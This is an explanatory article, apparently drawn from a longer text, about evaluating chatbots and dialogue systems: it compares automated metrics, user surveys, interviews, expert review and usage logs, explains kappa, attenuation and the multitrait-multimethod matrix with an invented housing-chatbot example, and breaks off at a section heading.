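# Evaluating conversational systems with several methods at once, and why the methods disagree

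## Four ways of finding out how well a conversational system works

A conversational system is software that holds a dialogue with a person in text or speech. Examples include telephone assistants that follow a script, voice assistants such as Siri, and chatbots built on a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. *Quality Assessment Methods for Textual Conversational Interfaces* (Coppola and Ardito, 2021) traces the evaluation of such systems to the early 1970s, when psychiatrists put two early chatbots, Eliza and Parry, through versions of the Turing test. In that test, a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation alone.

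What counts as working well depends on the system's purpose. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) divides the field into task-oriented systems, which help with a defined job such as booking a ticket, conversational agents, which chat without a set task, and question-answering systems. A ten-minute conversation is a good sign for a chat companion but a bad one for a ticket-booking system. Chatbots built on language models do not fit neatly into these categories. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the best-equipped ones also call other software, remember earlier sessions and plan several steps ahead. Each of these abilities can fail separately. Coppola and Ardito counted 123 different quality attributes and metrics in 118 publications.

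There is seldom one correct reply to score a conversational system against. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a reported break-in. The dataset holds one target reply, "When was the break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt?" would serve just as well. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. A booking system partly avoids it, because someone can check at the end whether the ticket exists. For most other conversations, evaluators need a substitute for the single correct reply. Four are common: a computed score, users' answers to a questionnaire, longer interviews with users, and the judgement of professionals.

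### Automated metrics

An automated metric is a score that a program computes without a human judging each case. The evaluator assembles a test set of questions or half-finished dialogues, runs the system on it, and has the program score every output. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, Finch and Choi (2020) examined 20 recent papers on open-ended chat systems and found that the most common metrics measure how closely a reply resembles a human-written reference reply. Fourteen of the papers used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences the two replies share. Other metrics measure how closely the reply relates to the preceding conversation, how varied the system's wording is, how well the model predicts the test set's text, or whether the reply contains the right names and facts.

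Counting shared words can rank an absurd reply above a sensible one. If the reference is "When was the break-in?", the sensible reply "Was anything stolen?" shares one of its three words with the reference, while the absurd reply "When was the party?" shares three of its four. Real metrics are more refined, but any score that counts shared words against a single reference has the same weakness.

The usual metric for task-oriented systems is task completion, in its simplest form a yes or no for each conversation. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, point out that completion is harder to establish than it seems, because a user who ends the conversation may not have got what they came for, and an expert may consider a matter resolved with less detail than a novice needs. Some systems therefore ask users whether their request was dealt with, and others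 guess using a classifier, a program trained to sort cases into categories.

The newest kind of automated metric is the model judge, a language model that receives the conversation with instructions on what to look for and returns a score or a preference. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of them used older automatic metrics, which the study counts separately from model judges. The share using model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

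Because an extra case costs little, test sets are large. One that Guan and colleagues describe has 4,208 turns in 1,388 dialogues.

### User surveys

In a user survey, people who have talked to the system answer fixed questions about it, usually on a numerical scale and only once, after the conversation ends. They know what they wanted and how the exchange felt, but often can't tell whether what the system told them was true.

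The setting varies widely. Deriu and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 36 people received instructions and scenarios, tried to solve tasks with a spoken system while a supervisor stood by to guide them, and then filled in a questionnaire. Such control makes conditions comparable but less realistic, since the participants are pursuing a goal they were given. Field studies are more realistic but less controlled. In the Spoken Dialogue Challenge, the organisers routed evening calls about Pittsburgh bus times to the competing systems and asked the callers for feedback at the end. Researchers also use crowdsourcing platforms to recruit large numbers of paid participants quickly.

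Many ratings that papers report as "human evaluation" come from people who never talked to the system. In what Finch and Choi call static evaluation, a person reads an excerpt from a conversation between other people, to which the system has added only the last line, and rates that line. The rater cannot tell whether the system contradicts itself from one turn to the next, because the excerpt contains only one of its turns. In interactive evaluation, the rater talks to the system and then rates it. Of the 20 papers they reviewed, 16 used static evaluation, two used interactive evaluation, and none combined both with automated metrics.

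### Interviews

An interviewer works from a guide of questions and follow-up prompts, which can be almost a questionnaire or just a loose set of topics. Analysts then label transcript passages that express the same idea with a shared code, such as "did not trust the answer" or "rang the office instead", and look for patterns among the codes. Interviewees judge the system from memory, sometimes weeks after using it, and can bring up things that nobody thought to ask about. Analysts also use their own judgment when they decide which code fits a passage.

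Samples are small because the aim is to collect the range of experiences, and at some point, called saturation, new interviews stop adding to it. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022), a review of 23 articles, found that studies with real interview data reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, mostly where the interviewees were similar and the question was narrow. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) re-examined five finished studies of 30 to 70 online interviews each and found that 90% of all the codes had appeared by between the 15th and the 23rd interview. The remaining 10% kept appearing almost until the last interview, so a dozen interviews can easily miss a rare problem. They also cannot show how common a problem is. If four of twelve interviewees mention one, the share among all users could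 plausibly be from about one in seven to three in five.

### Expert review

In expert review, people with relevant professional knowledge assess conversations, or the system itself, using a rubric (a written set of scoring criteria), a checklist or their own judgement. The reviewers normally work from transcripts. They can recognise errors that a user would miss, but they can only infer what the user needed.

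Medicine has produced many such reviews. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five specialists with at least 15 years' experience each rated the replies of five language models to questions about bone stress injuries. The researchers hid which model had written each reply and cut characteristic opening and closing phrases that might have identified it. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which humans, mostly clinicians, rated the answers of language models. In 47 of the studies the panel had five or fewer people, and in 22 of those it had only one or two. Five-point scales were the most common instrument, followed by rubrics that researchers had written for their own studies, which makes one study's "accuracy" hard to compare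 with another's. Some panels of clinicians also scored how understandable or empathetic an answer was, though patients would seem better placed to judge that.

### Usage records

A fifth kind of evidence is usage records, which a system logs automatically while it is in operation: conversations, return visits, clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and dialogues abandoned halfway. *Conversational Agents*, a manifesto by 22 researchers including Bauer and Chen, puts two methods in this category. In log analysis, researchers look for patterns in past interactions. In online A/B testing, the operator shows each user one of two versions at random and compares what the two groups do.

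Usage records cover every user, including those who would never fill in a questionnaire, and they track behaviour over months. But they don't include users' judgements of the system. A user who leaves after one reply may have found the answer or lost patience, and the log entry is the same in both cases, so usage records more often supplement the other methods than replace them.

| Method | How evaluators carry it out | Who judges | What the judge has to go on | When | Usual sample |
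|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated metric | Run the system on a test set and compute a score | A program, sometimes a language model, under rules the evaluator chose | The text of the reply, often with a reference answer or instructions | Before release, and again after every change | Hundreds to thousands of cases |
| User survey | Put fixed questions with rating scales to users | People who have used the system | Their own goal and experience, seldom the correct answer | Usually once, right after the conversation | A few dozen in a laboratory, hundreds or more in the field |
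| Interview | Ask open questions from a guide, then code the transcripts | Users, with an analyst interpreting | Memory of one or many conversations, and their circumstances | Days or weeks after use | About 10 to 25 people |
| Expert review | Rate conversations with a rubric, a checklist or free judgement | Professionals in the subject | Transcripts and professional knowledge, not the user's situation | After the conversation | Two to five reviewers, a limited number of replies |
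| Usage records | Analyse logs or compare two live versions | Nobody directly; analysts infer from behaviour | What users typed, clicked and abandoned | Continuously, while the system runs | All traffic, or a large part of it |

Bauer and colleagues conclude from differences of this kind that evaluators should decide which qualities matter before picking a method, since any quality that lies in the user's experience requires actual users. The choice of qualities also determines how long the evaluation should last. A single reply can show whether an answer is accurate, but trust develops over many conversations, so a questionnaire at the end of the first won't capture it.

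### Parallel and sequential evaluation

An evaluator who wants to use more than one method has to decide how they relate. *How to Construct a Mixed Methods Research Design* (Schoonenboom and Johnson, 2017) separates two questions that people often confuse. Simultaneity is whether the team collects both sets of data at about the same time. Dependence is whether the results of one component determine what the team does in the other. Interviews and a survey can take place in the same week and still be dependent, if the analysts read the survey results first and then search the transcripts for explanations.

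In a sequential evaluation, the results of one study shape the next. *How to … do mixed‐methods research* gives two examples. Fisher and colleagues interviewed 27 people about prescribing by hospital pharmacists, then turned the themes into the items of a survey, which had 274 respondents. Shahhosseini and Hamzehgardeshi worked in the opposite order, starting with 361 questionnaires on what helps or hinders nurses' continuing education and then interviewing 25 nurses about their perceptions.

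Parallel evaluation means applying two or more methods to the same system in the same period, analysing each separately, and only then comparing the results. In an example from outside computing, *Organizational factors influencing recreational therapy program effectiveness in veterans’ nursing homes* ranked organisational factors once by questionnaire scores and once by their prominence in the qualitative data, then compared the two rankings. Using the methods in sequence is better for someone who does not yet know what to ask, but the second result is then no longer an independent check on the first. A survey built from interview themes will tend to find those themes, and it will have no questions about anything the interviewees left out. Triangulation is the use of several methods on one question so that each can expose the weaknesses of the others. For this purpose, analysing the results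 separately matters more than collecting them in the same period.

### Correlation, kappa and confidence intervals

Correlation compares two methods by measuring whether their scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. For example, a metric might give five replies the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a human gives the same replies 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both sets average 3. Subtracting 3 from every score, multiplying the two results for each reply and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. If the two sets had matched exactly, the sum would have been 10, so the correlation is 8/10, or 0.8.

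Correlation ignores the level of the scores. A judge who gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and a colleague who gives them 3, 4 and 5 have a correlation of 1 and do not agree on a single reply. Where agreement itself is the question, researchers count how often two judges choose the same category. That count flatters them, however, because judges who hardly ever find fault will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

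κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 answers, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They pass the same 85 and fail the same 5, so they agree on 90%. If each had passed 90% and failed 10% at random, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had passed 50 and failed 50, still agreeing on 90%, the agreement expected by chance would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

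*Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures* sets out Landis and Koch's labels for kappa, under which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are a convention, and they can be misleading when the data are lopsided. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027. Nearly all their answers fell in one category, so almost all of the agreement would be expected by chance. When kappa is low but percentage agreement is high, the distribution of the answers should therefore be checked before the judges are blamed.

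A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the evaluator examined only a sample of cases. For a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* cases, a common approximation to the 95% interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A system that gets 92% of 500 test questions right has an interval of about 2.4 percentage points either way, from 89.6% to 94.4%. With 50 questions, the margin grows to 7.5 points. If the evaluator drew many new samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it is just as narrow when the questions test the wrong thing. That is a problem of validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

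### An invented example: the housing-advice chatbot

Imagine a charity that runs a chatbot for tenants and evaluates it in parallel. All the figures are made up.

- On a test set of 500 short questions, the chatbot scores 92%. The program counts a reply as correct if it states the right legal rule.
- In a questionnaire that appears when a conversation reaches its end, 250 users give it an average of 4.3 out of 5.
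- Twelve people, whom the charity picked from everyone who had opened the chatbot that month, give interviews. They say that they give up on it when a case is complicated, for instance when rent arrears and a dispute over repairs come together.
- Three housing lawyers read 80 of its answers and find that ten of them, one in eight, omit a deadline.

These look like reports on different products. Yet no one need have made a mistake.

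Suppose the chatbot has 1,000 conversations in the month, and in 150 of them a tenant with a complicated case gives up halfway. Those tenants never reach the questionnaire, so the average rating of 4.3 covers only the other 850 conversations. If the 150 had answered and each given the chatbot a 2, the average would have been (850 × 4.3 + 150 × 2) / 1,000, just under 4. The interviewees' complaint and the good rating are consistent because the charity chose its interviewees from everyone who had opened the chatbot but surveyed only those who had stayed to the end.

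The test set leaves out complicated cases for another reason. It includes only questions that have one short answer, and a case that mixes arrears with repairs doesn't have one.

The reply "Yes, you can challenge this notice at the tribunal" states the right rule, so the program counts it as correct, but a lawyer fails it because it doesn't mention that the tenant has 14 days to act. The program's rule might pass 74 of the lawyers' 80 answers, or about 92%, possibly including all ten with a missing deadline. The lawyers' sample is small, and the interval around one in eight runs from roughly 5% to 20%, but even its lower end is compatible with the other results. The rating of 4.3 is also compatible with them, because a tenant who doesn't know that a deadline exists can't mark the chatbot down for leaving it out and is unlikely to bring it up in an interview.

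## Why methods differ and what their agreement proves

The charity's four results no longer conflict once we know who answered the questionnaire and what the program counted as correct, but evaluators often have only the scores. Measurement theory, which grew out of educational and psychological testing, describes what a score contains and what can be concluded when two scores agree or conflict.

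A construct is the quality that an evaluator wants to know about, such as accuracy or satisfaction. Evaluators can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from ratings, clicks and transcripts.

### The three parts of a score

In the classical theory, which Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, apply to systems that generate text, an observed score is a true score plus an error. Random errors fluctuate from one measurement to the next and balance out over many repetitions. Systematic errors persist however often the evaluator repeats the measurement. A systematic error that comes from the way of measuring, and not from the system's quality, is a method effect. Written out, a score has three parts:

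score = construct + method effect + random error

Suppose one of the housing chatbot's answers deserves 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy. Tenants are generous to polite replies, which adds 0.6, and this particular tenant clicks carelessly, which takes off 0.2, so the tenant's score is 3.9. A lawyer marks strictly, which takes off 0.5, and happens to be in a good mood, which adds 0.1, so the lawyer's score is 3.1. The 0.8-point gap is 1.1 points of method effect minus 0.3 points of random error. If the tenant also took "accurate" to mean "easy to follow", the two scores would measure different constructs.

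Two methods can disagree because they measure different constructs, because their method effects differ, or because at least one of them is noisy. More data reduces only the noise. If tenants tend to rate legal answers generously, recruiting a thousand of them instead of ten won't remove that bias, nor will it make their ratings of clarity measure legal accuracy.

Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so it stays the same if a lawyer takes half a point off every answer, but it can change if the lawyer marks down only the informal ones.

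Differences in construct are easy to overlook when everyone says they are measuring "quality". *Measure only what is measurable* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2025) found that the two research communities evaluating customer-service chatbots mostly study different things. Language-technology researchers look at properties of the conversation, such as coherence and correctness, and prefer automated metrics. Communication scientists use questionnaires and interviews to study effects on the customer, such as satisfaction, attitude to the brand and willingness to use the chatbot again. A chatbot can become more coherent without improving customers' attitude to the brand. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also doubt that every construct shows up in the conversation. If a customer only clicks through a menu of buttons, the log contains hardly any information about how the customer felt,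 so no metric computed from it can measure that.

### Noise and the ceiling it puts on agreement

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under the same conditions. As a number, it is the share of the variation in the scores that is not random error:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the random error / variance of the observed scores)

Evaluators can't observe the random error directly, so they estimate reliability, for instance by scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Xiao and colleagues did this with 16 automated metrics on summaries by 17 models. Word-overlap metrics are deterministic, so they give the same scores each time. Metrics built on a language model were less stable, and for some the correlation fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability.

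A metric's scores can also depend too much on which test cases are in the set. For METEOR, a metric that compares a text with a reference, the consistency across 100 news articles was 0.966, and the models' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38. The expected error in one model's score is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966), or about 0.07, and Xiao and colleagues advise against reading much into a smaller difference between two models. This threshold is lenient, because if the two models' errors are independent, the error in the difference is √2 times as large, about 0.10.

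High reliability doesn't show that a score means what its name suggests, because method effects repeat themselves just as faithfully as the construct does. Validity needs other evidence. The usual evidence is agreement with a second method, and here noise causes trouble again, since it makes two methods look less related than they are:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of method A × reliability of method B)

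The formula follows from the fact that random errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. They therefore add nothing to the variation that the two sets of scores share, but they do increase the spread of each set. This lowers the correlation, which is the shared variation divided by the product of the two spreads. Statisticians call this effect attenuation.

If a user survey has a reliability of 0.5, expert ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.8, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.44. Even a perfect true correlation would produce an observed correlation of only 0.55. Someone who concludes from the 0.44 that users and experts value different things may be mistaking measurement noise for disagreement.

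Averaging more ratings raises the highest correlation that can be observed. If one user's rating of a conversation has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four comparable ratings has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8, and the observed correlation with the experts rises from 0.44 to 0.55, even though the chatbot and the judges' opinions haven't changed. An evaluator can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. That correction depends on the accuracy of both reliability estimates, and it removes random error but not method effects.

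### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

To separate the quality being measured from the effects of the measurement method, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods each and correlating every score with every other. They regarded any test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the quality being measured with a procedure that could also measure something else. A single score can't show how much the quality and the procedure each contribute. A single correlation between two methods can't show this either, because it may be low if either method is poor.

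In a hypothetical study, tenants rate several hundred conversations with the housing chatbot for accuracy and for their own satisfaction. Lawyers then read the same conversations and rate accuracy and how satisfied the tenant seemed. The table shows invented correlations between the ratings, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Survey: accuracy | Survey: satisfaction | Experts: accuracy | Experts: satisfaction |
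|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: accuracy | (0.80) | | | |
| Survey: satisfaction | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Experts: accuracy | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| Experts: satisfaction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | (0.70) |

Tenants' accuracy ratings correlate much more strongly with their own satisfaction ratings (0.60) than with the lawyers' accuracy ratings (0.30). Much of what the survey records as accuracy is a general impression of the conversation that tenants carry over from one question to the next, which psychologists call a halo effect. The lawyers' ratings also show a halo effect (0.50). Noise doesn't explain the weak agreement on accuracy, because correcting the 0.30 correlation for the reliability of both groups' ratings raises it only to 0.40.

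These figures assume that 30% of the variation in each survey score reflects the construct, 50% the tenant's general impression and 20% random error. For the lawyers' scores, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the lawyers' general impressions are unrelated to the tenants'. The two constructs, accuracy and satisfaction, correlate at one third. The two accuracy scores share only the construct, so they correlate at 0.30. The two survey scores share the general impression, which contributes 0.50, and the correlation between the constructs adds a third of 0.30, or 0.10, for a total of 0.60.

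A charity that ran only the survey would see the 0.60 and might report that accurate answers make tenants satisfied. The real relation in this example is about half as strong. The correlation between tenants' accuracy ratings and lawyers' satisfaction ratings is too low, at 0.10, because method effects and noise dilute it. Dividing 0.10 by 0.30 gives the correct value of one third, but this requires the whole matrix.

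Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons in such a matrix. First, scores for the same quality from two methods should correlate clearly above zero, as they do here at 0.30, which is evidence of convergent validity. Second, this correlation should exceed those between different qualities measured by different methods, as 0.30 exceeds 0.10. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method, but it does not for either the survey or the lawyers. Fourth, the qualities should correlate with one another in a similar pattern whichever method is used, which takes at least three qualities to check. The last three comparisons test discriminant validity, such as whether a measure of accuracy captures something other than satisfaction.

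Real matrices often look no better. In a study by Mayo that Campbell and Fiske reprint, peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort, which were also measured objectively. The two peer ratings correlated at 0.66. Peer-rated intelligence correlated at 0.46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. A study of attitudes to authority shows how a high correlation within one method can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which seems to confirm that people have one general attitude to authority. But between the interview and a checklist of traits, attitudes to the father correlated at 0.40 and attitudes to the boss at −0.10, so nothing outside the interview supported its measure of attitudes to the boss. Campbell and Fiske concluded from all the matrices they had found that method effects typically outweighed trait effects.

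What agreement proves depends on how different the methods are. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum: agreement between nearly identical procedures is evidence of reliability, and it becomes evidence of validity as the procedures grow very different. Agreement between two runs of the same model judge is near the reliability end. If a model judge's verdict that a booking conversation succeeded matches the record of bookings made, that agreement is much closer to evidence of validity.

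When two methods don't converge at all, Campbell and Fiske leave three explanations open: neither method measures the quality adequately, one of them measures something else, or the quality is not a single thing. For example, "helpfulness" in a quick factual exchange and in a long conversation about debt could be two different constructs.

### Triangulation and other purposes of mixing methods

Campbell and Fiske described their approach as a methodological triangulation. The sociologist Norman Denzin gave the term a wider meaning. Denzin (2015), in *Triangulation*, distinguishes four types:

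- Data triangulation varies the time, the place or the people, for example by collecting ratings on weekdays and at weekends.
- Investigator triangulation uses several observers, such as two analysts who code the same interviews.
- Theory triangulation interprets the same material under more than one theory. An evaluator might read abandoned chats once as failures of the software and once as sensible decisions to phone a human.
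- Methodological triangulation uses more than one method, or several versions of one method, such as two differently worded questionnaires.

Only a combination of different methods can reveal a method effect inherent in questionnaires. Similarly, ten analysts reading the same interviews will all miss what the interviewees don't mention.

Checking one result against another is only one purpose of combining methods. *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs* (Greene, Caracelli and Graham, 1989) reviewed 57 evaluations of educational and social programmes and identified five purposes, which *Beyond integration* (Krumsvik and Johansen, 2026) summarises. The examples in the table are invented.

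| Purpose | What the evaluator wants | Example for the housing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Triangulation | Corroboration of one finding by another method | Ask in both the survey and the interviews whether tenants trust the answers |
| Complementarity | Elaboration or clarification | Ask interviewees what they meant by a 4 out of 5 |
| Development | Results from one method that help to design the next | Turn interview themes into survey questions |
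| Initiation | Contradictions and new perspectives | Look for tenants who gave top marks to wrong answers |
| Expansion | A wider range of questions | Test legal accuracy with a program, and interview tenants about what they did next |

Agreement between methods counts as success only when the purpose is triangulation. An evaluator who pursues initiation hopes the results will conflict. In expansion, the methods answer different questions, so their results can neither confirm nor contradict each other. Many evaluators don't keep these purposes separate. Greene and colleagues found that evaluators commonly said they were triangulating but used designs that didn't allow it.

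Parallel evaluation is the design best suited to triangulation. Creswell and Plano Clark, in *Choosing a Mixed Methods Design* (2006), called it the Triangulation Design and listed it as one of four major types. They later called it the convergent design.

*Healthcare professionals’ conceptualizations of palliative care and readiness for early integration* surveyed health professionals in Finland, asking them to rate their agreement with statements about palliative care and to define it in their own words. The researchers analysed the ratings and definitions separately, scoring the definitions against 25 components from clinical guidelines, and then looked for people who endorsed the idea without describing it fully. They expected the ratings to hide these gaps, because nearly everyone picks the top of the scale for a statement that sounds right. Ratings could hide gaps in the same way when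 a chatbot's users all "strongly agree" that it is helpful.

*How do community-based eye care practitioners approach depression in patients* distinguishes four possible outcomes of comparing two sets of results: confirmation, where both lead to the same interpretation; complementarity, where they lead to different but compatible conclusions; expansion, where they overlap in part and one reaches further; and discordance, where they conflict. The researchers based their interview questions on the topics of three questionnaire scales, which made the results more comparable but less independent. Anyone who compares methods has to make some trade-off of this kind, because results can agree only on a question that both methods address.

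### The objection that shared biases produce false agreement

Two methods with similar method effects can agree closely and both be wrong. For example, two model judges that favour long replies will both score a long, mistaken answer above a short, correct one, and their agreement will look like evidence that the long answer is better.

Campbell and Fiske faced a version of this problem in a study of 124 clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and their teammates, while a panel of staff rated them all. The staff had seen the other ratings before giving their own. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. The staff's prior knowledge may explain the higher correlation, but so may the fact that staff and teammates both judged from outside and their scores combined several people's opinions. Campbell and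 Fiske still based their main conclusions on the teammate and self-ratings, which were the most independent of each other.

Their advice was to choose methods that differ in where the data come from, who observes and how observations are turned into scores. Some evaluators of language models now design their studies this way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. It uses human ratings as the main criterion because model judges may share biases with the models they rate, and it never lets a model judge rate a model from its own provider. That rule prevents judges from favouring their own provider's models, but it doesn't remove biases shared by models from all providers, which only the human ratings can expose.

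The matrix also offers a partial defence. Suppose the lawyers in the housing example had seen the tenants' ratings first, so that their general impressions drifted towards the tenants'. Every correlation between the survey and the lawyers' ratings might rise by 0.20. Agreement on accuracy would rise from 0.30 to 0.50, which looks like a success, but the correlation between one group's accuracy ratings and the other's satisfaction ratings would also rise, from 0.10 to 0.30. The gap would stay at 0.20, and Campbell and Fiske recommend judging validity by that gap rather than by the level of agreement.

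This works only if the shared bias affects all the qualities alike. If tenants and lawyers both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, but the tone doesn't affect their satisfaction ratings, only the agreement on accuracy rises, and the matrix looks better than it should. Detecting such a bias requires a method that doesn't share it, such as checking each answer against the statute.

### The objection that different methods study different things

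Other critics doubt that two methods can ever address the same thing. If a survey and an interview differ enough to be independent, it is hard to be sure they address the same issue, and if they are similar enough to guarantee that they do, their agreement means little.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman took the extreme position that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept and should strictly have its own name. By that standard, there is no reason to expect "accuracy by survey" and "accuracy by expert review" to agree. Campbell and Fiske replied that someone with only one method cannot separate the quality being measured from the side effects of measuring it. They asked for some convergence between methods, not complete agreement, and thought that separate names might become appropriate once theories were better developed. On this view, evaluators can test whether two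 methods measure the same quality by checking whether their accuracy scores agree more with each other than either method's accuracy scores agree with the other's scores for a different quality.

Sociologists raised more radical objections. Denzin reports David Silverman's argument that every social action is unique to its situation, so nobody can observe the same one twice. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba thought it a mistake to expect one investigator to corroborate another. Nigel and Jane Fielding denied that using several methods necessarily increases validity, but they favored combining methods to add breadth and depth. Others hold that quantitative and qualitative methods can't be combined because they rest on incompatible philosophies, although many researchers think studies that have combined them refute this. Denzin himself came to regard triangulation as an alternative to validation,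 with the aim of reaching in-depth understanding rather than objective truth.

How much this matters for a conversational system depends on the question. Any judge can check the same transcript to see whether an answer mentions the 14-day deadline. Whether the tenant felt taken seriously is closer to what Silverman had in mind, because the feeling may change between the end of the chat and an interview three weeks later. The two accounts can then differ without either being wrong.

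Krumsvik and Johansen argue on similar grounds that agreement is no better a result than disagreement. In their example, symptom scores show that a psychological treatment helps on average, while interviews show that some patients got worse or hardly improved. Both findings can be right, since the scores describe the group and the interviews describe individuals.

Part of the dispute arises because people use "triangulation" to mean two things. Alexander, Cronin and colleagues, in *Triangulation and integration*, separate the process of combining methods from the claim that the resulting knowledge has a special status. An evaluator may learn a great deal by combining a survey with interviews without being entitled to say that one has validated the other.

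### Measurement theory applied to language systems

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued for this way of thinking in computing. They pointed out that many quantities in software, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, are constructs that the program can only infer, and that harm often arises when the computed number does not match the construct. Wallach and colleagues extended the argument to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate the broad concept people have in mind, the evaluator's precise definition, the instrument that applies that definition, and the individual measurements. Two teams that disagree about a chatbot's "safety" can then find out whether they chose different definitions or whether one team's test is poor.

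Xiao and colleagues built a multitrait-multimethod matrix from expert ratings of 1,700 machine-written summaries. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the matrix treats each expert as a method. Different experts' coherence ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. A single expert's ratings for coherence and relevance correlated nearly as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71, although the two qualities are defined differently. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were partly rating one underlying characteristic twice. The correlations are across only 17 models, though, and a better model may simply write summaries that are both more coherent and more relevant.

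The model judges in the same study distinguished the qualities even less. One version of G-Eval, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to score texts, was instructed to rate coherence, but its scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. It is better described as a measure of general quality, although an evaluator who checked only the 0.65 would have called it a fairly good measure of coherence.

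Researchers sometimes interpret these matrices too favourably. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two automated ways of extracting psychological traits from text, and finds that their scores for the same trait have an average correlation of just 0.06. It attributes this to the methods producing different absolute values, but that difference alone wouldn't lower a correlation. It also counts in the methods' favour that different traits don't correlate. But two sets of unrelated numbers would produce the same matrix, and the matrix fails the basic requirement that the methods converge on the same trait.

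*EviDial* (2026), by contrast, has the pattern that Campbell and Fiske hoped for. Its traits are nine symptoms of depression, and its methods are five protocols for judging which symptoms can be assessed. The same symptom under different protocols correlates at 0.74 on average, and different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. The paper still does not treat this as independent confirmation of validity, which is reasonable, since all five protocols could make the same mistake about the same symptom.

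The broadest application so far covers benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a scoring rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike. A gender-bias benchmark and a racial-bias benchmark from the same test family agreed more closely than two gender-bias benchmarks from different families.

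Desai and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal would correlate. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match or a model judge) was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they distinguished only between model judges and all other formats, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement. A model's rank on these tests thus depended more on whether a model judge scored them than on what they were supposed to measure.

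The well-known benchmark BBQ is meant to detect social bias, but models' accuracy on it follows their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. This may be because models can get its questions wrong through bad reasoning as well as bias. For example, one question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say, but a model that is biased or reasons badly may choose John. By contrast, results on a benchmark for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, followed results on other over-refusal tests much more closely than results on any test of ability.

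Desai and colleagues don't take weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several distinct qualities. Strong agreement among ability benchmarks is also ambiguous. Tests of knowledge and of reasoning rank the models very similarly, which could mean that the tests measure the same thing or that a general ability raises a model's results on all of them. The analysis doesn't separate these two explanations.

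## Automatic scores compared with human ratings

Researchers check whether an automatic test agrees with people by having people rate the same replies that the test scored. Desai and colleagues compared automatic tests only with one another, so their results cannot show whether any of the tests agrees with people.

### Counting shared words

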